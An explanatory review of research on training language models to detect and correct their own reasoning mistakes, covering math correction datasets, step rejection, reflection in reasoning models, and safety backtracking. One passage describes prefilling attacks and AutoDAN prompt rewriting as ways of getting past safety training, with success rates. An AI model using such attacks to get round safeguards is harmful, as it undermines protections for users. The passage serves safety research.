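5. Fine-tune a new model on the original and altered solutions together, leaving the wrong steps out of the training loss.

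The five-way split is meant to produce varied mistakes. A model that had already trained on a solution would tend to reproduce it, so most of its samples would be close copies of the correct step.

Stage 3 uses 16 attempts so that a later slip is less likely to get a correct step labeled "wrong". If the model has probability p of reaching the true answer from a given step, all 16 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. This is about 3% when p is 0.2 but 44% when p is 0.05, so a correct step in a very hard problem can still be labeled "wrong" because the model rarely succeeds from it. A false step can also be labeled correct if the model recovers from it, or guesses the answer, in just one of the 16 attempts.

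Comparing the model's chance of success before and after a step would help to distinguish a bad step from a hard problem, but 16 attempts at each point are usually too few to detect a change reliably. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used that many attempts with three reasoning models and could reliably detect a change at only 2.3% to 24.0% of steps. In one solution, the estimated chance of success fell from 89% to 19% without a detectable drop at any single step. Some solutions may go wrong gradually, which leaves no obvious step to correct.

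A larger model, Llama-3-70B, was given both the wrong step and the correct one, and wrote the reflections and improvements. The trained model has to write the same kind of explanation before it has a fix, which may be why its explanation in the puppy problem was muddled even though the new step was right.

The last stage uses a loss mask. Fine-tuning normally raises the probability of every token in the training text, so it would teach the model to make the mistakes as well as to correct them. The mask excludes the tokens of the wrong step from the loss. They remain in the context, so the model learns what to write after a wrong step without being trained to write one.

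### What the correction examples added

The procedure produced 532,000 correction examples. Yan and colleagues added them to the 395,000 original examples, fine-tuned six models on the combined 927,000, and compared these models with ones fine-tuned on the originals alone.

| Model | GSM8K, originals only | GSM8K, with corrections | MATH, originals only | MATH, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
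| Llama-3-8B | 81.1% | 82.9% | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.5% | 75.5% | 24.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.6% | 91.7% | 45.7% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 79.3% | 82.5% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 84.1% | 84.8% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2-Math-72B | 88.9% | 88.9% | 54.7% | 55.1% |

The gains are modest, and they are smallest for the two Qwen models. On another test, Mathematics, Llama-3-70B gained 5.1 points, but Mistral-7B lost 1.3 and Qwen2-Math-7B lost 3.1. With voting over 32 solutions per question, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K still rose, from 86.2% without the correction examples to 87.3% with them.

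The correction examples might have helped only by changing the mix of questions, since harder questions produce more wrong steps and so appear more often. To test this, Yan and colleagues repeated original solutions until the mix of questions and the total number of examples matched the combined data. Llama-3-8B trained on this set scored 78.5% on GSM8K, lower than with the originals alone, and 30.9% on MATH, about the same. The mix of questions therefore doesn't explain the gains.

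However, this control only repeats text, while the correction examples add new text, some of it from a much larger model. Without the reflections and improvements, Llama-3-8B scored 81.7% on GSM8K and 32.3% on MATH. The larger model's explanations therefore account for about 70% of the gain on GSM8K and a third of the gain on MATH. When Yan and colleagues built corrections around newly generated solutions instead of the originals, the scores were lower, at 80.0% and 31.0%.

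Yan and colleagues do not report how often the trained models corrected a step, how often the correction worked, or how often the models changed a step that was already right. Without these counts, we cannot rule out that the gains came partly from better first attempts, which produced most of the gains in response-level training.

This training may not require many examples. *LEMMA* (2025) used only 88,900 examples to train Llama-3-8B to learn from errors. The model reached 38.3% on MATH, five points higher than with S3C-MATH, but only 79.2% on GSM8K.

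### Putting mistakes into pretraining

Ye and colleagues used a program to generate the problems, the solutions and the mistakes, so they knew which steps were wrong. Each problem defines many quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of backpacks in each of a school's film studios, and asks for one of them. The arithmetic is simple and uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 22, returning to 0 after 22, so 17 + 13 = 7. The hard part is choosing the order of the calculations, because a quantity can be calculated only after all the quantities it depends on. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity too early.

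Ye and colleagues first looked at models trained only on correct solutions. A small classifier that used a model's internal activations could predict with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. When the model had made a mistake, however, the classifier recognised it only about 60% of the time. They then used the classifier during generation. Whenever it detected a mistake, the software returned to the end of the previous sentence and the model sampled the next sentence again. On problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, while a perfect detector raised it much more.

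The next experiment added mistakes to the pretraining text. At the start of each sentence in a solution, with probability p, the program named a quantity that could not yet be calculated, then added a marker meaning "go back". This taught the model to abandon a step as soon as it had named the wrong quantity, before doing any arithmetic. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so a higher p left room for fewer problems.

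The table shows results on the longest problems from two sets. The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations in the first set and up to 21 in the second, so both tests are harder than anything in training.

| Training text | 23 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| Mistakes with p = 0.05 | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| Mistakes with p = 0.2 | 91.6% | 91.7% |
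| Mistakes with p = 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.9% |

Masking the mistakes made little difference to accuracy, and the models did not learn to make many of them. With p = 0.2, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A correct sentence still comes next 80% of the time in the training text, and the mistakes are spread at random over many quantities, so a correct sentence remains the most likely choice. S3C-MATH may still need its mask, because its wrong steps are the kind a model is likely to write, which may make them easier to learn.

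Teaching correction after pretraining was much harder. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on text with p = 0.2 using LoRA, which saves compute by training only small matrices added to a frozen model. Average accuracy across all their tests was 91.8% before LoRA and between 85.2% and 92.9% after it, depending on the size of the matrices and whether the mistakes were masked. Pretraining on the same kind of text gave 96.2%. Fine-tuning every weight gave 96.9%, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining.

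The team's one-page summary of *Physics of Language Models* concludes that fine-tuning brings no significant gain and that pretraining data must include mistakes. The first claim holds for LoRA but not for full fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues' models had no corrections in their pretraining text, but models such as Llama-3 probably had some, so the second claim may matter less for them.

Real mistakes with known corrections are hard to collect, so Ye and colleagues also tried fake ones. They took a later step from the same correct solution, inserted its opening too early and followed it with the "go back" marker. Some of these were not mistakes, because the two steps could come in either order. The fake mistakes still seem to help, but only in moderation. Accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose to 91.0% with p = 0.2, but average accuracy across all the tests fell to 74.6% with p = 0.5,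 whereas real mistakes at that same rate gave the best results.

### Preferring a correction to an ignored error

The examples in S3C-MATH show a model what to write after a wrong step, but not what to avoid. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) adds examples of what to avoid, using a method called Self-Fix Step-DPO. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of texts, making the preferred text more likely relative to the other.

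The first stage teaches the model to write better steps. Each training pair has the same question and the same correct steps so far, followed by either a right next step (preferred) or a wrong one. In the second stage, the context already includes the wrong step. The preferred text is a phrase that signals an error, such as "Wait", followed by the right step, and the other text is the step that came next when the error went unnoticed. In the puppy problem, the context would end with 2 × 365 = 730. The model would learn to prefer an error signal followed by 2 × 185 = 370 over the addition 180 + 730 = 910.

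Let c be the correction and s the step that ignores the error. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to each, and π₀ the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it. The second stage minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(s)/π₀(s))])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the correction becomes more likely relative to carrying on. The wrong step needs no mask, because the loss covers only the text after it.

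The first stage used 10,000 pairs and the second 8,416. In a second version of the method, GPT-4o explained each error, and the explanation went between the signal and the right step. The study trained seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average gain in percentage points, calculated from the scores for each model. The last two tests are 385 problems from the Chinese university entrance exam and 272 undergraduate science problems.

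| Training | MATH | GSM8K | Entrance exam | Undergraduate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Both stages | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Both stages, with explanations | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

On MATH and the entrance exam, most of the gain comes from the first stage, which doesn't teach correction. The second stage contributes more on the science problems, but its 2.5-point gain there is only about seven questions per model. The second stage also depends on the first. Two Qwen2-7B models trained on the second stage alone were less accurate on MATH than before training.

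One of the trained models was asked what share of the working day a custodian spends cleaning 80 classrooms over five 8-hour days, at 15 minutes per room. It divided the 20 hours of cleaning by a single 8-hour day and got 250%. It first identified the multiplication by 100 as the mistake, redid the calculation and got 250% again. It then stated that a percentage of the day can't exceed 100, recalculated using the 40 working hours in five days, and correctly answered 50%. The untrained model also identified 250% as impossible but kept repeating the same calculation, so the training helped here with finding the cause of the error, not with detecting it.

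The study also measured error recall, the share of wrong steps that a model flags. After training with both stages, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 33.2% of its wrong steps, compared with 49.9% after training with *LEMMA* and 54.6% with S²R. But it scored higher on MATH with Self-Fix Step-DPO, at 51.0%. It scored 48.5% with *LEMMA* and 48.7% with S²R, both below its original 50.4%.

Error recall doesn't count false alarms, which could explain this pattern. In one problem, each of 11 players must pass a ball to every teammate three times, which takes 11 × 10 × 3 = 330 passes. The LEMMA model first answered 165, got 330 when it checked, and then returned to 165 because 330 didn't match its earlier result.

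The study's self-correction rate is harder to interpret. The study defines it as the share of right answers among solutions in which the model corrected itself, but parts of the discussion treat it as how often models correct themselves. With both stages, the rate rose for five models and fell for two, including Llama-3.1-8B, where it went from 37.0% to 28.8%. If the definition is accurate, Llama-3.1-8B was then right in fewer than a third of the solutions it corrected. Models may correct themselves mostly on problems they would otherwise get wrong, so a low rate would not show that the corrections did harm.

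### Discarding a bad step

Software can also delete a bad step so that the model doesn't have to write around it. Xiong, Liu and colleagues trained a LoRA add-on that lets a model score each of its own steps before keeping it. If the score is too low, the software discards the step and the unchanged model samples another from the same point. The software limits both the attempts at each point and the total number of rejections.

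To train the add-on, they estimated the model's chance of solving each problem at the start and after each step. They labelled as "reject" the first step where this chance had clearly fallen by a set proportion from its starting value. They left later steps unlabelled, because a low chance there might only reflect the rejected step. The add-on also trained on good and bad steps sampled from the same point, so that it could not succeed just by learning which problems are hard. Reinforcement learning then rewarded decisions that led to right answers.

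Across five sets of competition problems, this raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy from 54.5% to 64.6% while generating 1.21 times as many tokens as a single answer. A vote over eight solutions scored 62.4% with 8.11 times as many tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the method raised accuracy from 56.7% to 66.8%, but voting reached 70.6% with 7.34 times as many tokens. These token counts leave out the computation needed to score the steps.

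Ye and colleagues had gained only two points on their hardest problems from a similar procedure. The results can't be compared directly because the models and problems differ, but the quality of the detector clearly matters. Qwen3-14B's accuracy did not improve when Xiong, Liu and colleagues had the software reject steps at random.

### Abandoning an unsafe answer

Deletion is particularly useful when the text could do harm. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a reset marker when a response became unsafe and then start again. The software shows the user only what comes after the marker, although the model can still use the abandoned text as context. In one example, a user asks for a manifesto urging workers to commit violence. The ordinary model writes it, while the trained model writes "Sure," then resets and asks the user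 to explain what they want in a non-violent way.

The training had two stages. In the first, the model saw the beginning of an unsafe response and learned to follow it with the marker and a safe response. As in S3C-MATH, the loss excluded the bad text. The second stage used DPO to train the model to prefer resetting over completing an unsafe response. To discourage needless resets, it also included pairs that favored finishing a safe response over resetting and writing an unsafe one.

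The first stage had little effect. Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of 1,033 prompts designed to test safety, and 4.8% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 5.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. After the second stage, it reset on 49.9% of the prompts, and 1.5% of its responses were unsafe. After ordinary DPO without resets, 5.2% were unsafe. The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting rate as 6.1%, but in the results 6.1% is the final rate for the smaller Gemma-2-2B, which started at 10.6%.

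Many of Llama's resets must have been unnecessary, since the ordinary model gave an unsafe response to only about one prompt in 20. These false alarms do little harm here because the response after a reset is almost always safe, but in mathematics, so many could ruin a lot of right answers. On the safety prompts, resetting delayed the first useful word by about a second and reduced the system's output speed by about 12%. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

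Resetting also helped against deliberate attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's response, as if the model had already agreed to help. These attacks succeeded 85.0% of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 2.6% of the time against the one that could reset. AutoDAN, an automated method that rewrites prompts to get past a model's safety training, still succeeded 37.0% of the time, down from 84.0%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues warn that the method may not carry over to reasoning errors, which are harder to recognise than unsafe text.

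A full reset is wasteful if a long and useful response contains one offensive sentence. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li et al., 2025) trained models to mark the harmful passage, repeat it and write a replacement, leaving the rest of the response unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava et al., 2026) shortened this to a pair of markers that give the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete. The software removes those tokens from what the user sees, and the model continues writing.

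Sel, Keshava and colleagues first fine-tuned models on safe responses with harmful passages inserted, then used reinforcement learning on the models' own responses. Another model judged each response. A safe response received a reward of 1 whether or not it contained a successful deletion, so writing something harmful and then deleting it brought no extra reward. A needless deletion received −0.5, a failed correction −0.2 and an uncorrected violation −1. On a set of harmful requests, 14% to 17% of attacks succeeded after fine-tuning alone, and 1% to 2% after reinforcement learning. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed.

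Reasoning models can also go wrong in their reasoning before they start to answer. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains them to recover without relying on fixed examples, which Kumar and colleagues found go out of date. A separate safety model checks the reasoning and cuts it off where it first becomes unsafe. The reasoning model is then trained to continue from that point to a safe answer. The method stores a limited amount of this unfinished reasoning and discards the oldest items first, so the model trains on its recent errors.

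Of these safety studies, the one by Sel, Keshava and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that correction itself helps. When they stopped the trained model from using its deletion markers, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the original model. Most of the improvement therefore depended on deleting harmful text, although a model that has learned to rely on deletion may write less carefully than one that could never delete.

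## What reflection changes in reasoning models

The training methods described so far deliberately teach correction, using examples that contain corrections or rewards for making them. Reasoning models often re-examine their work without this training. Their developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning contains many phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Researchers call this kind of text reflection. It looks like self-correction, but a model can also reflect on a right answer and confirm it.

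### How rewarding final answers can increase reflection

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company trained this model by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained. A fixed template contained instructions to reason first and then answer, but none to check anything. DeepSeek gave the model one reward for a right answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags, but didn't score the reasoning itself.

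The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares a model's attempts at the same question. The model writes 16 outputs, and output i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes every token in an output more likely if the output's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four of the 16 outputs are right, and the outputs' rewards differ only in accuracy, which earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the right outputs contain a "wait" and a recheck more often than the wrong ones do, rechecking becomes more likely, even though no one has labelled any corrections. But every token in an output shares the same advantage,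 so training also reinforces pointless checks in right outputs. It also can't reinforce reflection that never occurs in the samples.

During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. Responses also grew much longer, which would raise the raw count of almost any word. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. Response length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200, so the higher limit may explain part of the spike.

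The report's famous example comes from an intermediate version of the model. Asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, the model squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation. Later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. The algebra printed before this remark is correct, and the new attempt begins with the same squaring. The example therefore shows that the model returned to its work unprompted, but not that it found a particular mistake.

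### Whether the training created the reflection

DeepSeek described this behaviour as emerging from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that claim by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, on 500 MATH questions. The base model already reflected fairly often. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it interrupted itself with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

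Liu, Chen and colleagues also found a reason for responses to grow that is unrelated to better reasoning. GRPO divides each response's effect on training by its length. A wrong response of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets, so the model learns to make its wrong responses longer. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong responses stopped getting steadily longer.

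Other work also finds that reflection starts before reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that models could recover from misleading reasoning at checkpoints throughout pretraining. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reflected unprompted on MATH500, though far less often than a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Reinforcement learning can still increase reflection. *SRPO* (2025) reports another training run in which reflection, correction and backtracking gradually became more frequent.

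The most thorough study of the question is recent. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, followed the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They looked at 18 cases of reinforcement learning applied to a base model that hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 the trained model still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and used the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (The 10.8% is low partly because of the prompt template.)

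The word "wait" usually came from training data. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every training stage, it appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after a middle stage that included reasoning written by other models. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. Reinforcement learning can also remove the word. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions containing sentences that begin with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6% and it no longer wrote "wait".

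So a model can improve greatly without this sign of reflection, and the effect of reinforcement learning on the habit depends on the starting model and the training recipe. But the study counts uses of the word "wait", and a model can reconsider a step without writing it. The models studied also have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show what happened in the much larger R1-Zero.

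### What happens after the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured whether reflections change anything, which counting them doesn't show. It identified every point in a model's reasoning where the model reached a candidate answer, meaning one it had not yet committed to. The study collected 3,427 outputs from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The models ranged from 7 billion parameters to the 685 billion of DeepSeek-R1-0528.

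Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each piece of reasoning line by line and recorded every line that gave a candidate answer or a value one trivial step away from one. For example, if a problem asks for the last two digits of N and a line gives N as 2016, the candidate answer is 16. A separate program then marked each candidate right or wrong, and gpt-oss-120b did not solve the problem or judge the answer itself. Four people checked 426 extracted candidates from 100 outputs and accepted 94% of them, but this check could not reveal candidates the model had missed.

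Kang and colleagues counted the text between two successive candidate answers as one reflection. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning both answers were correct or both were the same wrong answer. Usually, less than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

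The table gives average accuracy over the five problem sets. The last column, calculated from these averages, is the gain divided by the share of first candidates that were wrong. Reflection also changes some right answers to wrong ones, which reduces the gain, so the true share of wrong first candidates that it fixes is at least this high.

| Model | First candidate | Final answer | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of wrong first candidates |
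|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 2.9 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 2.8 | 7% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 2.4 | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3.1 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 1.6 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 3.5 | 19% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 3.0 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 1.5 | 14% |

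These figures are more favourable to reflection than the headline figure of "under 2%", which depends heavily on how many first answers were wrong and how often the model repeated itself. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B averaged 6.94 candidate answers per output, so 100 outputs contained about 594 reflections. Only 7.8% of its first candidates were wrong, so even if the model had fixed all of them, just 1.3% of its reflections would have turned a wrong answer right.

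Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 92.2% to 97.4%, so it fixed at least two-thirds of its wrong first answers. DeepSeek-R1-0528 did equally well, rising from 95.2% to 98.4%. Some of these apparent fixes may be measurement errors, since about 6% of extracted candidates were faulty and an extraction error could make a correct first answer look wrong. On the much harder AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 70.8%, a gain equal to 9% of its wrong first answers.

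The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Qwen3-8B averaged 3.72 candidate answers on AIME 2025, about half as many as on MATH500. Kang and colleagues conclude that the amount of reflection is poorly matched to problem difficulty.

If most reflection only confirms an answer, software could stop it early. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to spot candidate answers and cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Allowing up to three candidates on problems that seemed likely to need correction saved 24.5% and lowered accuracy to 81.8%. Reflection after the first answer therefore improves accuracy, but only a little for the number of tokens it uses.

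### What models learn from text full of reflection

Kang and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning on long, reflective reasoning makes models more accurate. They took correct outputs in which the right answer came up more than six times and cut them off at the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer. The model that had written each output then completed it with a final answer. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each, with different amounts of reflection. Because the token count was fixed, the number of problems fell from 6,754 in the set with the least reflection to 3,405 in the set with the most.

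Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on sets of reasoning text that contained different amounts of reflection. When Qwen3-8B wrote the reasoning, models trained on the most reflective set were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least reflective set. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning, the gain was 3.8 points, of which reflection contributed 1.15. They suggest that reflective text exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

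These training sets contained mostly confirmations, so models could learn little about correction from them. A second experiment therefore varied the share of training outputs that contained a wrong candidate followed by a right one, from none to all. Changing this share made no difference. After a wrong candidate, the fine-tuned Llama model's next candidate was right 5.0% to 5.9% of the time, with no trend. For Qwen, the range was 3.6% to 4.6%. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that models learn little about correcting their own mistakes by imitating corrections.

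Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. SPOC and most S²R models also gained more from better first attempts than from correction, even though their training rewarded checking.

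### Corrections made before the first answer

*First Try Matters* measures only what happens after a first candidate answer, so it misses corrections made before that point. If a reasoning model working on the puppy problem writes 2 × 365 = 730, then corrects the step to 2 × 185 = 370 before reaching a total, its first candidate answer is five bags. The study would record a right first answer and no correction.

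On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,705 after it, which leaves plenty of room for step-level correction before the first answer. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from better step-level correction, but the study cannot separate this from the model making fewer mistakes in the first place.

Kou and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. OLMo-3's base model wrote it after 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of those without. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The trained model was better at distinguishing the two kinds of opening, but it also wrote "wait" more often in both cases.

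A model that detects errors fairly well can still write "wait" mostly after correct steps. If one step in 20 contained an error and the trained model's two rates applied to every step, about 87% of its "waits" would follow correct steps. A large majority of confirmatory reflections is therefore expected from a model that rarely makes mistakes, and doesn't show that the model can't detect them. However, the test measures only detection. A model can write "wait" and then approve the error, and an inserted error may be easier to notice than one of the model's own.

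Many reflections within a solution seem unnecessary. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied passages in which a model reaffirms earlier text, usually after a correct step. These passages tend to open with a word to which the model had given a fairly low probability, as if continuing the solution had been nearly as likely. The researchers blocked "wait" during decoding whenever its probability fell below a threshold. Responses became 18.7% shorter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 8.4% shorter for Qwen3-32B, while accuracy stayed about the same. The models could still write "wait" when its probability was higher, and those instances more often introduced other kinds of reflection.

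### When a model keeps producing new solutions

Reasoning models often finish one solution and then try another. *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first solution is usually the best and that later ones do more harm than good. Excluding problems on which the first and later solutions were all right, 79.1% of Qwen3-8B's cases on AIME 2025 were wrong throughout, 15.5% went from right to wrong and 5.4% went from wrong to right. The model therefore fixed about 6% of its wrong first solutions. Across five models and two tests, changes from right to wrong always outnumbered changes from wrong to right.

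This conflicts with Kang and colleagues' results, in which the same model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by 2.9 points after the first candidate. Both studies find that the model seldom corrects a wrong answer on this test, so they disagree about how often it replaces a right one with a wrong one. This is probably because Kang and colleagues compare the first candidate with the answer the model finally submits, whereas Jiang, Dong and colleagues appear to judge the later solutions themselves. A model can go wrong in its second solution and still submit the answer from its first. Kang and colleagues' comparison is the relevant one for anyone who only uses the final answer.

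Jiang, Dong and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-8B could correct an error that someone pointed out. They inserted a prompt signalling a mistake early in the reasoning and sorted the responses into three types. In a true correction, the model finds the error and fixes it. In a refusal, it denies the error or leaves it in place. In a fake correction, it changes the wording but keeps the same faulty logic.

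| Where the model was when prompted | True correction | Fake correction | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| In a later solution | about 5% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

The prompt tells the model that there is an error, so this is evidence about locating and repairing errors. It favours correcting early, before much text depends on the mistake. But the errors still present in a later solution may be harder ones, because the model did not correct them as it wrote. The fake corrections matter for every study that counts reflective words, because they contain the same phrases as real corrections.

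The study's other measurements depend more on language models as judges. The judges found an average of 1.1 separate chains of error in Qwen3-8B's first solutions to GSM8K problems, although the model answers about 94% of these problems correctly. Either most of the errors did not lead to wrong answers, perhaps because the model corrected them, or the judges marked some correct steps as errors. Kou and colleagues give a reason for caution about such judges. Human experts who labeled 60 sentences from OLMo-3 found that genuine revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning, while one language-model judge found that they fell from 26.0% to 12.9%.

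Based on their findings, Jiang, Dong and colleagues built RED, which steers the first solution away from likely errors and stops the reasoning once the answer has settled. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 61.1% to 63.3% with half the tokens. Kang and colleagues' simpler rule of stopping at the first candidate lowered the same model's score on the same test from 70.8% to 65.0%. RED instead regularly samples interim answers, 12 for each of four different prompts, and stops only if they agree, so it includes a form of voting.

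### Over-reflection in small models

In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that small models can reflect too much. They studied two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, correct responses were shorter than wrong ones and contained fewer words such as "wait" and "hmm". Accuracy fell as the number of these words rose.

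That correlation alone doesn't show that reflection causes errors. Yu and colleagues also found that both models reflect more on harder problems, and a model is more likely to fail on those however much it reflects.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. Wrong answers received no reward, while right answers received 1 minus two penalties, one for reflective words and one for length, each measured against the average for right responses. The relative weight of the penalties depended on how many reflective words the response contained. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 53.1% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. The larger model's responses became 35.0% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. An earlier method that penalised only length shortened the smaller model's responses by 58.1% but raised its accuracy by only 1.4 points.

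Much of the reflection in these models was unnecessary, since the models improved without it. But removing it didn't necessarily cause the improvement, because the training also rewarded correct answers, which alone can raise accuracy.

### Rewarding useful reflection

Training can also improve reflection instead of reducing it. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) first had models criticise their own solutions. They kept the critiques that reached the right conclusion, whether the solution was right or wrong, and fine-tuned each model to write such critiques. They then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o scoring each response from 0 to 10 based on whether the reflection was truthful, offered a fix, identified the exact fault, checked it rigorously and moved the reasoning forward.

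| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 39.4% | 91.9% | 47.1% |
| Fine-tuned on its own correct solutions | 57.9% | 40.2% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
| Fine-tuned on its own critiques | 60.2% | 45.4% | 92.4% | 48.7% |
| Critiques, then reinforcement learning | 63.1% | 48.1% | 92.2% | 57.0% |

Critique training included no examples of answering a question directly, yet it helped this model more than the same amount of ordinary training. It helped DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, much less, adding only 0.1 points on average. Reinforcement learning added another 3.4.

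It is less clear that the reflections themselves became more useful. Wang and colleagues measure this with an "effective reflection ratio", the share of all reflective words that occur in correct responses. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.54. But the ratio goes up whenever a model gets more answers right. If every response contained the same number of reflective words, the ratio would equal the model's accuracy.

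Comparing right and wrong responses avoids this problem, and the comparison can be calculated from the published figures. On AIME 2024, the average wrong response originally contained about 3.6 times as many reflective words as the average right one. After all the training, the ratio was about 1.7. The model had therefore become less prone to reflecting at length on problems it then got wrong. Like Yu and colleagues' correlation, this comparison doesn't show how many errors the reflections fixed.

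### An open-ended task

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics, where each problem has one answer. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a task with many possible answers and firm rules. Eight models had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people look past an answer that seems obvious. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy an existing test question.

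In each session, a model wrote four questions, and three language models judged them. The model was told which questions had failed, explained why they failed, wrote itself advice and tried again. It retried only the failed questions, so the score could not fall. This procedure is prompted correction with external feedback, unlike the spontaneous reflection in the mathematics studies.

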